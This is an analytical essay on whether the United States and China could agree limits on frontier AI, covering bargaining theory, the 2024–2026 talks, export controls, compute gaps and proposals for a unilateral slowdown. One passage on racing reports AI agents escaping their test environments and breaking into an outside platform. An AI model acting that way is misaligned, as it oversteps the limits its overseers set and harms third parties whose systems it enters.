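# Is there a zone of possible agreement on international AI safety limits?

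## Bargaining ranges and the US–China talks on AI

A zone of possible agreement, or bargaining range, is the set of deals that every party to a negotiation prefers to no deal. It is not known whether the United States and China have such a range on advanced AI, and the answer may well differ by type of limit. Limits could range from a promise to warn the other side about an accident to an agreement to stop building more capable systems. The stricter proposals mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

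Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in 2024 and resumed talks in 2026. By the end of November 2026, the governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for reporting incidents. The US Treasury Secretary had also reported an understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions. Neither government had accepted a limit on AI development itself. Perhaps no such limit would leave both governments better off than having none, or perhaps one would but they cannot reach agreement on it. Better diplomacy can help only in the second case.

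### Alternatives, reservation points and ranges

In the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury advised negotiators to work out what they would do if the talks failed. They called the most attractive of these options the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA. In their view, a party should accept an offer if it is better than its BATNA and otherwise refuse it, however reasonable the offer sounds. They preferred this test to a bottom line fixed in advance, which tends to be arbitrary and hard to revise when new facts come in.

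Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, made the idea more exact in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982). Each party's alternative to a deal implies a reservation point, the worst deal the party would still accept. In a house sale, this is the lowest price the seller would take and the highest price the buyer would pay. If the seller's lowest price is below the buyer's highest, both would accept any price in between, and Raiffa called that range the zone of agreement.

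Deals between states have many terms, so a single price cannot always describe them. Each party places a value u(x) on a deal x and a value v on its alternative to a deal, and it accepts x when u(x) is at least v. The bargaining range is the set of deals that both parties would accept, each using its own u and v, and it is empty if no such deal exists.

Suppose the two governments are discussing a rule that developers in both countries must wait a fixed number of days after finishing one frontier model before they start training the next. In this hypothetical, Washington would accept a delay of at most 120 days, because with a longer wait it would lose more of its lead than the extra safety is worth. Beijing wants at least 80 days, because a shorter wait would not justify the trouble of letting inspectors in. Both would be better off with any delay from 80 to 120 days than with no deal, though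 they would still argue about the exact number, since Washington would like 80 and Beijing might like 120.

Now suppose an American laboratory finds a way to make its models safer without slowing down, which makes going it alone more attractive to Washington. Washington's ceiling drops from 120 days to 60. Beijing still wants at least 80, which leaves a 20-day gap and no possible deal, even though the negotiators may be just as skilled and well-meaning as before.

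Changes elsewhere in the bargain could open the range again. If a less intrusive method of inspection lowered Beijing's minimum to 50 days, anything from 50 to 60 days would be acceptable to both sides. A frightening accident might make the lack of a deal worse for both sides and shift both reservation points. Whether a range exists can therefore change over time, depending on what each side can do alone, what verifying a deal would require, and what else is being negotiated.

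Nobody outside the US and Chinese governments knows their reservation points. The governments may not know them either, since ministries can disagree about how damaging a breakdown in talks would be. Outsiders have to infer reservation points from what officials accept, refuse and fund. Public demands are poor evidence because negotiators have reason to exaggerate them.

### Why a range can go unused

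The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of how states can miss a deal that both would prefer. Wars destroy things, so before any war there should be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), Fearon asks why states fail to find it.

The puzzle is easier to see with another set of invented numbers. Two states dispute something worth 100. State A would win a war with a probability of 60%, and by fighting A would lose 10 and B would lose 15, whoever won. War is therefore worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 15 = 25 to B. A should accept any division that gives it at least 50, and B any that leaves it at least 25, so both do better than war if A gets between 50 and 75. The width of that range, 25, equals their combined losses from fighting. The argument assumes that the states agree on the odds, that they do not enjoy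 gambling, and that they can divide what they are disputing.

One of Fearon's explanations for failure is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. In the delay example, Washington would really accept up to 120 days and Beijing as few as 80. Washington claims that it cannot go above 90, hoping to settle near Beijing's minimum, and Beijing claims that it needs at least 110. These positions do not overlap, although the true range is 40 days wide. Either side could back down, but that would reveal its bluff and weaken its next claim. Honest statements do not solve the problem, because Washington would say the same thing whether its ceiling was really 90 or it was bluffing. To be believed, a government has to do something that a bluffer would be unwilling to do.

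Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, which can prevent a deal even between governments that are honest with each other. Suppose both sides sincerely agree to wait 100 days. Beijing knows that American laboratories may make an advance during the wait, after which Washington would tolerate only 60 days and would restart early. A promise of 100 days that will probably last 60 is worth no more to Beijing than a promise of 60, which is below its minimum. Beijing therefore refuses a deal that both sides want today, because no court can hold either state to its word. Inspection would help Beijing detect a secret restart, but it would not stop a government from leaving openly because its circumstances have changed.

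He also considered disputes over things the parties cannot divide, but gave this explanation less weight because states can usually compensate each other with something else. States can negotiate the length of a delay down to the day, but they cannot so easily divide being first to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost all intellectual work. A government that cares only about being first may be hard to compensate.

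Fearon's argument about war applies only partly to AI. He assumes that fighting brings losses to both sides, which guarantees a bargaining range, but competition in AI may not meet that assumption. A government that expects to win the race, and expects the winner to be safe, may see racing as a gain without any losses. If it believes this, rightly or wrongly, there may be no bargaining range. The absence of a deal on frontier AI is therefore as consistent with an empty range as with bluffing or mistrust, whereas Fearon's assumption rules out an empty range as an explanation for war.

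### Why two governments, and which commitments

One reason to start with the United States and China is their AI capability. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, called them "two leading AI powers" in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In an essay that month, analysts at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank in Beijing, argued that only these two countries have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead others toward an effective framework, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from a newsletter on AI safety in China. A Chinese institute has an interest in presenting China as one of only two countries able to lead, but Trump has also singled out China, saying that beating it is the main thing that matters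 in the AI race, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. If each government sees the other as its main rival, its alternative to an agreement depends largely on how it expects the other to act.

Each additional party whose consent a deal needs has its own reservation point, so for any given set of terms, adding a party can only shrink the bargaining range or leave it unchanged. If two governments have no range, adding a third will not create one unless it brings something to trade.

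However, a limit that binds only two countries loses value if developers elsewhere can catch up, or if companies can move their work abroad. Some Chinese experts also object to a bilateral arrangement on principle. According to the newsletter's summary, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University opposes leaving the rules for AI to a handful of technologically advanced states and wants the Global South to help write them. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to extend the existing US–China position on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and then to the United Nations. The American government, by contrast, resists global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and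 incident channel*). Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. For now, two-party talks are the format that both governments have accepted.

Seven kinds of commitment could come up in such talks. The list below orders them roughly from least to most demanding, based on how much freedom a government gives up and how much the other side would need to see to trust it.

1. Incident alerts. Each government tells the other about a serious AI accident or attack. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, has proposed mechanisms of this kind, and warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other.
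2. Human control of weapons. A person, rather than a machine, decides on the use of nuclear weapons or on other major military action. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and looks for agreed "red lines" instead.
3. Action against misuse. Both governments work to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors.
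4. Shared testing methods. The two sides compare how they evaluate advanced models for dangerous abilities, or run safety exercises together or in parallel.
5. Declarations of compute. Each side reports its large stocks of AI chips and its largest training runs. Compute means the chips and processing used to train and run AI models.
6. Caps on training. Developers stay under a ceiling on the compute in a single training run, or wait a minimum time between model generations, as in the invented example.
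7. A full halt. Both countries stop developing more capable frontier models, either for a set time or until they meet some agreed condition.

The order is rough, and a commitment's place in it can change a lot depending on the details. A bare statement that humans control nuclear weapons is a small concession, but letting foreign officers check the claim inside a command system would be among the most intrusive items on the list.

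American or Chinese officials have publicly raised each of the first four subjects. The AI passages in the two governments' published accounts of their 2026 summits do not mention caps, a halt or declarations of compute. The Chinese experts in the newsletter do not ask for them either. Xiao calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends narrow areas where the two countries' interests overlap. Cai supports exchanges on incident reporting and model evaluation, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States defines alone. Cai also worries that AI security could become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models and the movement of researchers. These views are not official policy and may understate what Beijing would accept in private, but they suggest that even sympathetic Chinese specialists start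 with the least demanding measures on the list.

### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

No published account of the talks describes a signed agreement on AI. The public record consists of statements that both governments have published and claims that only one of them has made, and the statements published by both deserve more trust.

American and Chinese officials held their first government-to-government meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Biden. The two delegations gave separate accounts and issued no joint text. On 16 November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a point both governments included in their summaries. This was a statement of principle with no procedure for checking compliance. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*,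 formal discussion of AI risks then stopped until 2026.

It resumed when Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May lists aircraft orders, beef, poultry and rare earths but does not mention AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, however, described coming talks on "AI protocols" as one of the visit's three most important achievements. He expected them to begin within four to eight weeks and to aim at keeping powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had hinted at something broader, urging both countries to "check brakes before setting off". On 19 May, Guo confirmed at a press briefing that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, but announced no agenda or starting date.

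The subject came up again on 20 September, when Bessent met the Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI part of the meeting in one sentence. Stan reports that the American delegation proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later produced the clearest result so far. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late on 25 September. In the passage reproduced by The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November 2026, and a communication channel for SI incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general,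 not just AI far beyond human ability. Trump prefers the term because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake.

Beijing confirmed the same two items the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese texts together, and they match almost phrase for phrase except on terminology. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government wrote "AI" throughout, as did Xinhua, the state news agency, in *Urgent* (2026). The name itself hardly matters, but this is a small, checkable case of one government announcing an agreement that the other's own text does not confirm.

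The dialogue and the channel are more certain, since both governments put them in writing, though the texts leave much open. Stan points out that the White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The closest thing to a formal document was a promise to sign a memorandum at a later date on crisis communications between the two militaries, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The AP concluded that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. It also quoted Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable.

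Bessent raised expectations again before the next summit. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said that the meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

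Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent described the main AI result on the television channel CNBC the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, as Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At one point he said the principle covered "any military decisions that SI makes", but elsewhere he limited it to "major military actions", which is a much narrower commitment. An automated system that shoots down incoming missiles makes military decisions within seconds, so a rule about any military decision would cover it, but a rule about major actions might not.

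The Chinese account is compatible with what Bessent described but does not confirm it. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua does not present this as something the two leaders agreed, and its article does not mention military decisions. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Until Beijing publishes something closer to Bessent's version, the Shenzhen understanding is best treated as an American report of a conversation. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is narrower, but it is better documented because both governments wrote it down.

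It is also uncertain whether the Shenzhen meeting was the "next exchange" promised for November. The Korea Times took the phrase to mean the leaders' meeting, while the AP wrote of a dialogue specifically on AI. Neither Xinhua's report on Shenzhen nor Reuters' report of the CNBC interview describes a session of the dialogue or an exchange of testing methods.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. It would be their fourth meeting of 2026. Reuters expects them to address the planned tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the trade truce, which they extended in September by only two months. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

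## What the United States can do without an agreement

If talks with China produce no limits on AI, the United States can keep racing, tighten its export controls, organize its allies or slow its own laboratories. It can also combine these options, and in late 2026 it was both racing and tightening controls. The better US officials think this combination is, the more China would have to offer to make a deal worthwhile.

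### Racing from the lead

American laboratories have the most capable models, so the simplest alternative to an agreement is to keep developing them. The appeal of this option depends partly on how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. Estimates from late 2026 range from about three to nine months.

The shortest estimate is from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Raschka took the score of the leading open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and found when a publicly available proprietary model first reached that score. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better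 open-weight model appeared. Such an estimate therefore depends on when in the release cycle it is made. It also leaves out models that American laboratories have built but not released, and Chinese models whose developers keep the weights private.

Other measures give longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open-weight models about four months behind on a general capabilities index and 4.4 months behind on the length of task a model can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The best open-weight model in that analysis was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts the overall American lead at six to nine months. Barry's figure probably matters more than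 Raschka's to a government worried mainly about cyberattacks.

The American lead in compute is much larger. Epoch AI estimated in October that the United States had acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China had about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. Epoch worked mainly from customs records, because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so its count may miss chips that smugglers later moved elsewhere. The shares imply an American advantage of seven or eight to one. Wang puts it at about seven, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, at nine.

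The American lead in compute should also last longer than the lead in model capability. One good Chinese release can close a capability gap of a few months, but China would need years to match the American stock of chips.

Racing harms the United States itself. In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned agent activity. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed the company by weeks to months, a large part of a three-month lead over China. Parrack also warns that China could close most of the lead overnight by stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets, and that the labs are not on track to protect themselves against a state.

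### Tightening export controls

Export controls are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or model access abroad. The most advanced AI chip that China can buy under license is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while they tried to build up their own chip industry, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne. Weak demand may mean that Beijing values self-sufficiency, or that Chinese companies had other ways to get better chips.

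Chinese companies that could not buy top Nvidia chips could still rent them over the internet from data centers in, say, Malaysia. On 15 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule against this. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that under the rule, anyone exporting advanced AI chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. By Nvidia's specifications,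 an H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Operators cannot stay below it by spreading the work over linked sites, and those already above it have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might divert them to China, but it makes an exception for qualifying American companies.

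It is hard to tell how much earlier controls slowed China. Washington began the current series in October 2022, and four years later China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, which suggests that the controls have kept a lot of hardware out of China. Yet its best models are only months behind. That does not prove the controls failed, since nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if their developers had been free to buy any chip.

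Many restricted chips also reached China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up there. According to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), Chinese companies and the Chinese military hold about $10 billion worth. A gigawatt of Nvidia hardware usually costs tens of billions of dollars, so the first estimate is several times larger than the second. By either estimate, part of China's progress under the controls came from chips that the controls were supposed to stop.

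Chinese developers have also trained models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, writes that Washington and the American laboratories acted together in November against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. In Parekh's account, this widens the gap from between three and six months to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. Both wrote within two weeks of the rule taking effect, before there could be evidence from models trained under it.

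How long the controls remain effective depends on enforcement. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe a choice between making technology deals with China and enforcing the controls robustly, and they expect something in between. Strict controls reduce American chipmakers' sales and give China more reason to develop its own chips.

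### Building a coalition of allies

Washington could also try to build and regulate AI with its allies, without China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have little time to pull ahead. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coalition of democracies in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Its members would coordinate on AI development, chip access, export controls, safety standards and defensive uses of AI, according to saanyaojha's summary in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*. *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that the United States should export advanced compute widely, but not to China.

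A coalition could add to the computing power on the American side and make smuggling harder. However, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick 2026) points out that exported infrastructure also gives Chinese models a platform to spread. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly become physical targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival.

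Export controls also make potential partners harder to recruit. The November rule places new license requirements on Singapore and Brazil, among others. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, an earlier attempt at worldwide licensing, drew protests from allies. Within four months, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Data centers last for years, so a coalition could outlast a lead in models. But the coalition's safety standards would apply only to its members, and an accident or attack involving a Chinese model would be as likely as before.

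### Slowing down alone

Some people in the industry want the United States to use part of its lead for safety whether or not China does the same. The most detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes a law that would require frontier developers to have risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators inside their laboratories. The law would block training or deployment when a model's safety had not kept up with its capabilities. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

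Under the speed limit described in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), a laboratory that finishes a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which exempts safety and security work. It has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so the company could drop them if competitors gained too much ground.

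A laboratory that obeyed such a law would lose less than 60 to 90 days of progress, because its researchers could keep working with older models. If it did lose the full 90 days and Chinese developers kept their pace, Raschka's gap of 93 days would shrink to three days, and Wang's gap of six to nine months would shrink to three to six months. A second 90-day wait would leave at most three months, even on Wang's figures. The real loss should be smaller, also because Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to learn from. Still, Amodei acknowledges that even six weeks is a lot when American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

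Parrack is more optimistic because Parrack sees compute as the American advantage that matters. Parrack proposes that the laboratories do research below their maximum speed but keep deploying AI. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion to compute, so Parrack estimates that at equal capability its research would be about 1.9 times as fast. The American laboratory could therefore match the Chinese pace with part of its compute and use the rest for safety.

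Even if the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could run far more copies of them. Suppose China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and each spends half a unit on research. The United States then has 8.5 units left for deployment and China has half a unit, which gives Parrack's ratio of 17 to one. If four American laboratories each spent half a unit on their own research, the ratio would still be 14 to one.

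The argument depends more heavily on the export controls. If they failed, China could buy enough chips to overcome its compute disadvantage while American laboratories slowed down. China might also pool its chips in one project, and then no single American company would have a 3.5-fold advantage. Parrack considers both possibilities and still concludes that the United States has room to slow down.

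Slowing down alone would make only American AI safer, and China would give nothing in return. A deal could also improve on this option more than on any other. If China agreed to a matching delay and kept to it, the United States could have the same extra time for safety work without using up its lead.

### Who sets the American reservation point

Any deal would need the president's approval, and Trump's administration has been inconsistent about AI safety. It dismissed Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September as a hoax, according to Parekh. Trump was also reluctant to add guardrails when he agreed to the incident channel with China that month. Yet Amodei credits the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with recommending industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

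Trump has also acted in both directions on chips. In November his administration tightened the export rules during a scandal over Nvidia chips reaching China. Nvidia's board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, but reinstated him 11 days later, citing input from senior levels of the government. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* reports that Trump said he "felt very strongly that he should come back".

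Bessent has been more consistent. When he announced the planned AI talks in May, he called the United States "the undisputed leader in the world", according to Semafor. In November he described the American lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, and said that the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. He evidently sees no conflict between staying ahead and negotiating, at least over commitments that do not slow American laboratories. His view matters because the Treasury is involved in both the talks and the controls. According to a BIS press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule, even though BIS belongs to the Commerce Department. Bessent has played down his earlier differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions.

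The laboratories' positions affect how difficult a domestic limit would be. Parekh reports that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours, while Huang dissented. Under a common rule, no company would have to fear that its American rivals would overtake it. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the legislation itself met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

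Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but this does not tell us much about a deal with China, because opinions on the talks do not divide by party. In May the Republican senator James Lankford supported them, and Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought the talks would probably lead to theft of intellectual property. A treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate and therefore votes from both parties. Trump could make a less formal agreement on his own, but a later president could abandon it more easily. Congress could make a deal harder by writing export controls into law, since Trump would then have less to offer Beijing. Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation on chips.

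### Whether a lead makes a deal easier

A lead in AI lets the United States show some restraint without falling behind, but it also gives the country more to lose. Which effect is stronger depends on the kind of limit.

If a 90-day wait bound both countries and both complied, the gap between them would stay about the same. Washington's main fear would be that China secretly carried on, which could shorten the US lead by up to 90 days. That would erase nearly all of a 93-day lead but leave about two-thirds of a nine-month lead. A longer lead should therefore make Washington willing to accept a longer wait or less thorough inspection.

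If the United States and China agreed to a fixed ceiling on capability at the level of today's best American models, Chinese developers could keep improving theirs until they reached it. On current estimates, the American lead would be gone in three to nine months, even if nobody cheated. The further ahead the United States is, the more it gives up by accepting such a ceiling. It would still keep some advantage, because it would have far more compute to run equally capable models.

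A lead also makes racing more attractive, especially to officials who believe that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a lasting advantage. In their view, each extra month of lead raises the chance of winning, so they would give up more by stopping. This view fits Wang's advice that Americans should settle their fears about AI in order to pull ahead.

American officials have a reason to wait for a stronger position if they believe the November controls will widen the gap to nine months, but they should prefer to negotiate now if they expect China to catch up. So far Washington has combined talks with pressure. It released the new chip rule four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent reported afterwards does not require any American laboratory to slow down.

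## What China can do without an agreement

If the talks produce no limits, China can keep following a few months behind the best American models while it builds its own chips and gives its models away. It can also put off serious bargaining until it is stronger.

### Following closely

Chinese developers can spend less by following American laboratories than by leading. Once an American laboratory shows that a method works, they know what to try, and they can learn from published papers and the outputs of American models. They also do their own research. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on only 2,048 export-grade Nvidia chips, and it published its methods for anyone to use, including American companies.

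*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) says that Moonshot's Kimi K3 shocked Silicon Valley in the summer of 2026 by coming close to the best American models. Washington argued over how much of the model's performance came from distillation, and Bessent floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies. China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

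Chinese developers can follow the leading US labs only if those labs leave them something to learn from. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access from China, according to the Associated Press article *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026). If they also kept their strongest models in-house, Chinese developers would have no outputs from those models to copy. And if AI begins to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow into a much larger gap in capability.

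China also depends on computing power that it does not fully control. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent through the cloud, and puts China's share at about an eighth. The American rule of November targets the rented chips. If it works, China will have to rely more on chips it can make itself.

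### Chinese chips, and the H200s left in Hong Kong

Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, or 41% of their home market, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Huawei made about half of them. Chip counts overstate the Chinese industry's strength, however, because each chip is much less powerful than a current Nvidia chip.

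Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. In computing power, Huawei's output will equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, and Nvidia's will equal 23 million. Huawei's total is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% if every uncertainty in the estimate is resolved in Huawei's favor. Huawei's best current chip has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100.

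The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's chips this year use slower memory, about a third use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The last figure may be too high, since *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. The stockpile of foreign HBM should run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

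Huawei now expects its next Ascend processor in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule, and plans new chips every year through 2029, according to an article in the state-run Global Times (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030, because Nvidia is improving too and has access to factories that can pack about twice as many transistors into the same area.

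Beijing has, surprisingly, turned chips away despite this shortage. Chinese companies seem eager for H200s, although Bessent said they had ordered few. Reuters reported in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On the mainland, the price of a server with eight H200s had tripled in a year, to more than six million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million weaker Nvidia cards that the export rules allow.

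The US government had cleared companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, but ByteDance and Tencent had received only about 10,000 each by August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and had no plans to resume, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

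The usual explanation for Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases is that it wants to protect its own chipmakers. Nvidia chips take sales from Huawei, and Washington could cut off the supply again. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) also cites concerns about cybersecurity. Officials allowed limited purchases for training models, where the shortage hurts most, but wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese chips. Analysts in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) described the opening as temporary relief, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

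This policy is denying China a lot of computing power. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong would add roughly two-thirds as much computing power as everything Huawei makes this year. A government that believed the next few months would decide the AI race would probably have let them in. Beijing could also be holding out for better chips, or counting on rented and smuggled ones, so the episode only suggests that it doesn't believe this. It is still better evidence than a speech, because Beijing is giving up computing power by keeping the chips out.

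### Open models, electricity, rare earths and a new organization

China also competes for users. According to the AP, the United States is pursuing the frontier while China seeks worldwide adoption through cheap, open-weight models. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, that Chinese experts see the spread of AI through the economy as no less important than the capability of the best model. On this view, a six-month lag in capability matters less if half the world builds its products on Chinese models.

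American companies use these models too, which gives China some influence that export controls do not affect. Bessent has said that the United States needs more open models of its own to compete. But a laboratory that publishes its weights cannot take them back or stop a criminal from removing the safeguards. Any deal to keep dangerous capabilities away from non-state actors would therefore require more of Chinese developers than of American ones, who mostly keep their weights private.

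China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it has enough power to make up for weak chips by linking many of them together. Huawei's CloudMatrix system connects 384 processors, while Nvidia's comparable rack has 72. But China is currently short of chips rather than power. Its electricity would become a bigger advantage if its chip factories caught up while American data centers were still waiting for grid connections.

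China's ability to limit rare earth exports is useful to it mainly as a threat. China refines around 90% of the world's supply of these metals, which go into magnets for cars, weapons and machinery. When it restricted exports in the spring of 2025, some foreign carmakers had to halt production lines. It announced much broader controls that October and suspended them weeks later as part of a trade truce, in which Washington also suspended an expansion of its own export controls. Beijing can therefore respond to new American restrictions with export limits that hurt American industry. The threat weakens each time China uses it, because its customers then invest in other suppliers.

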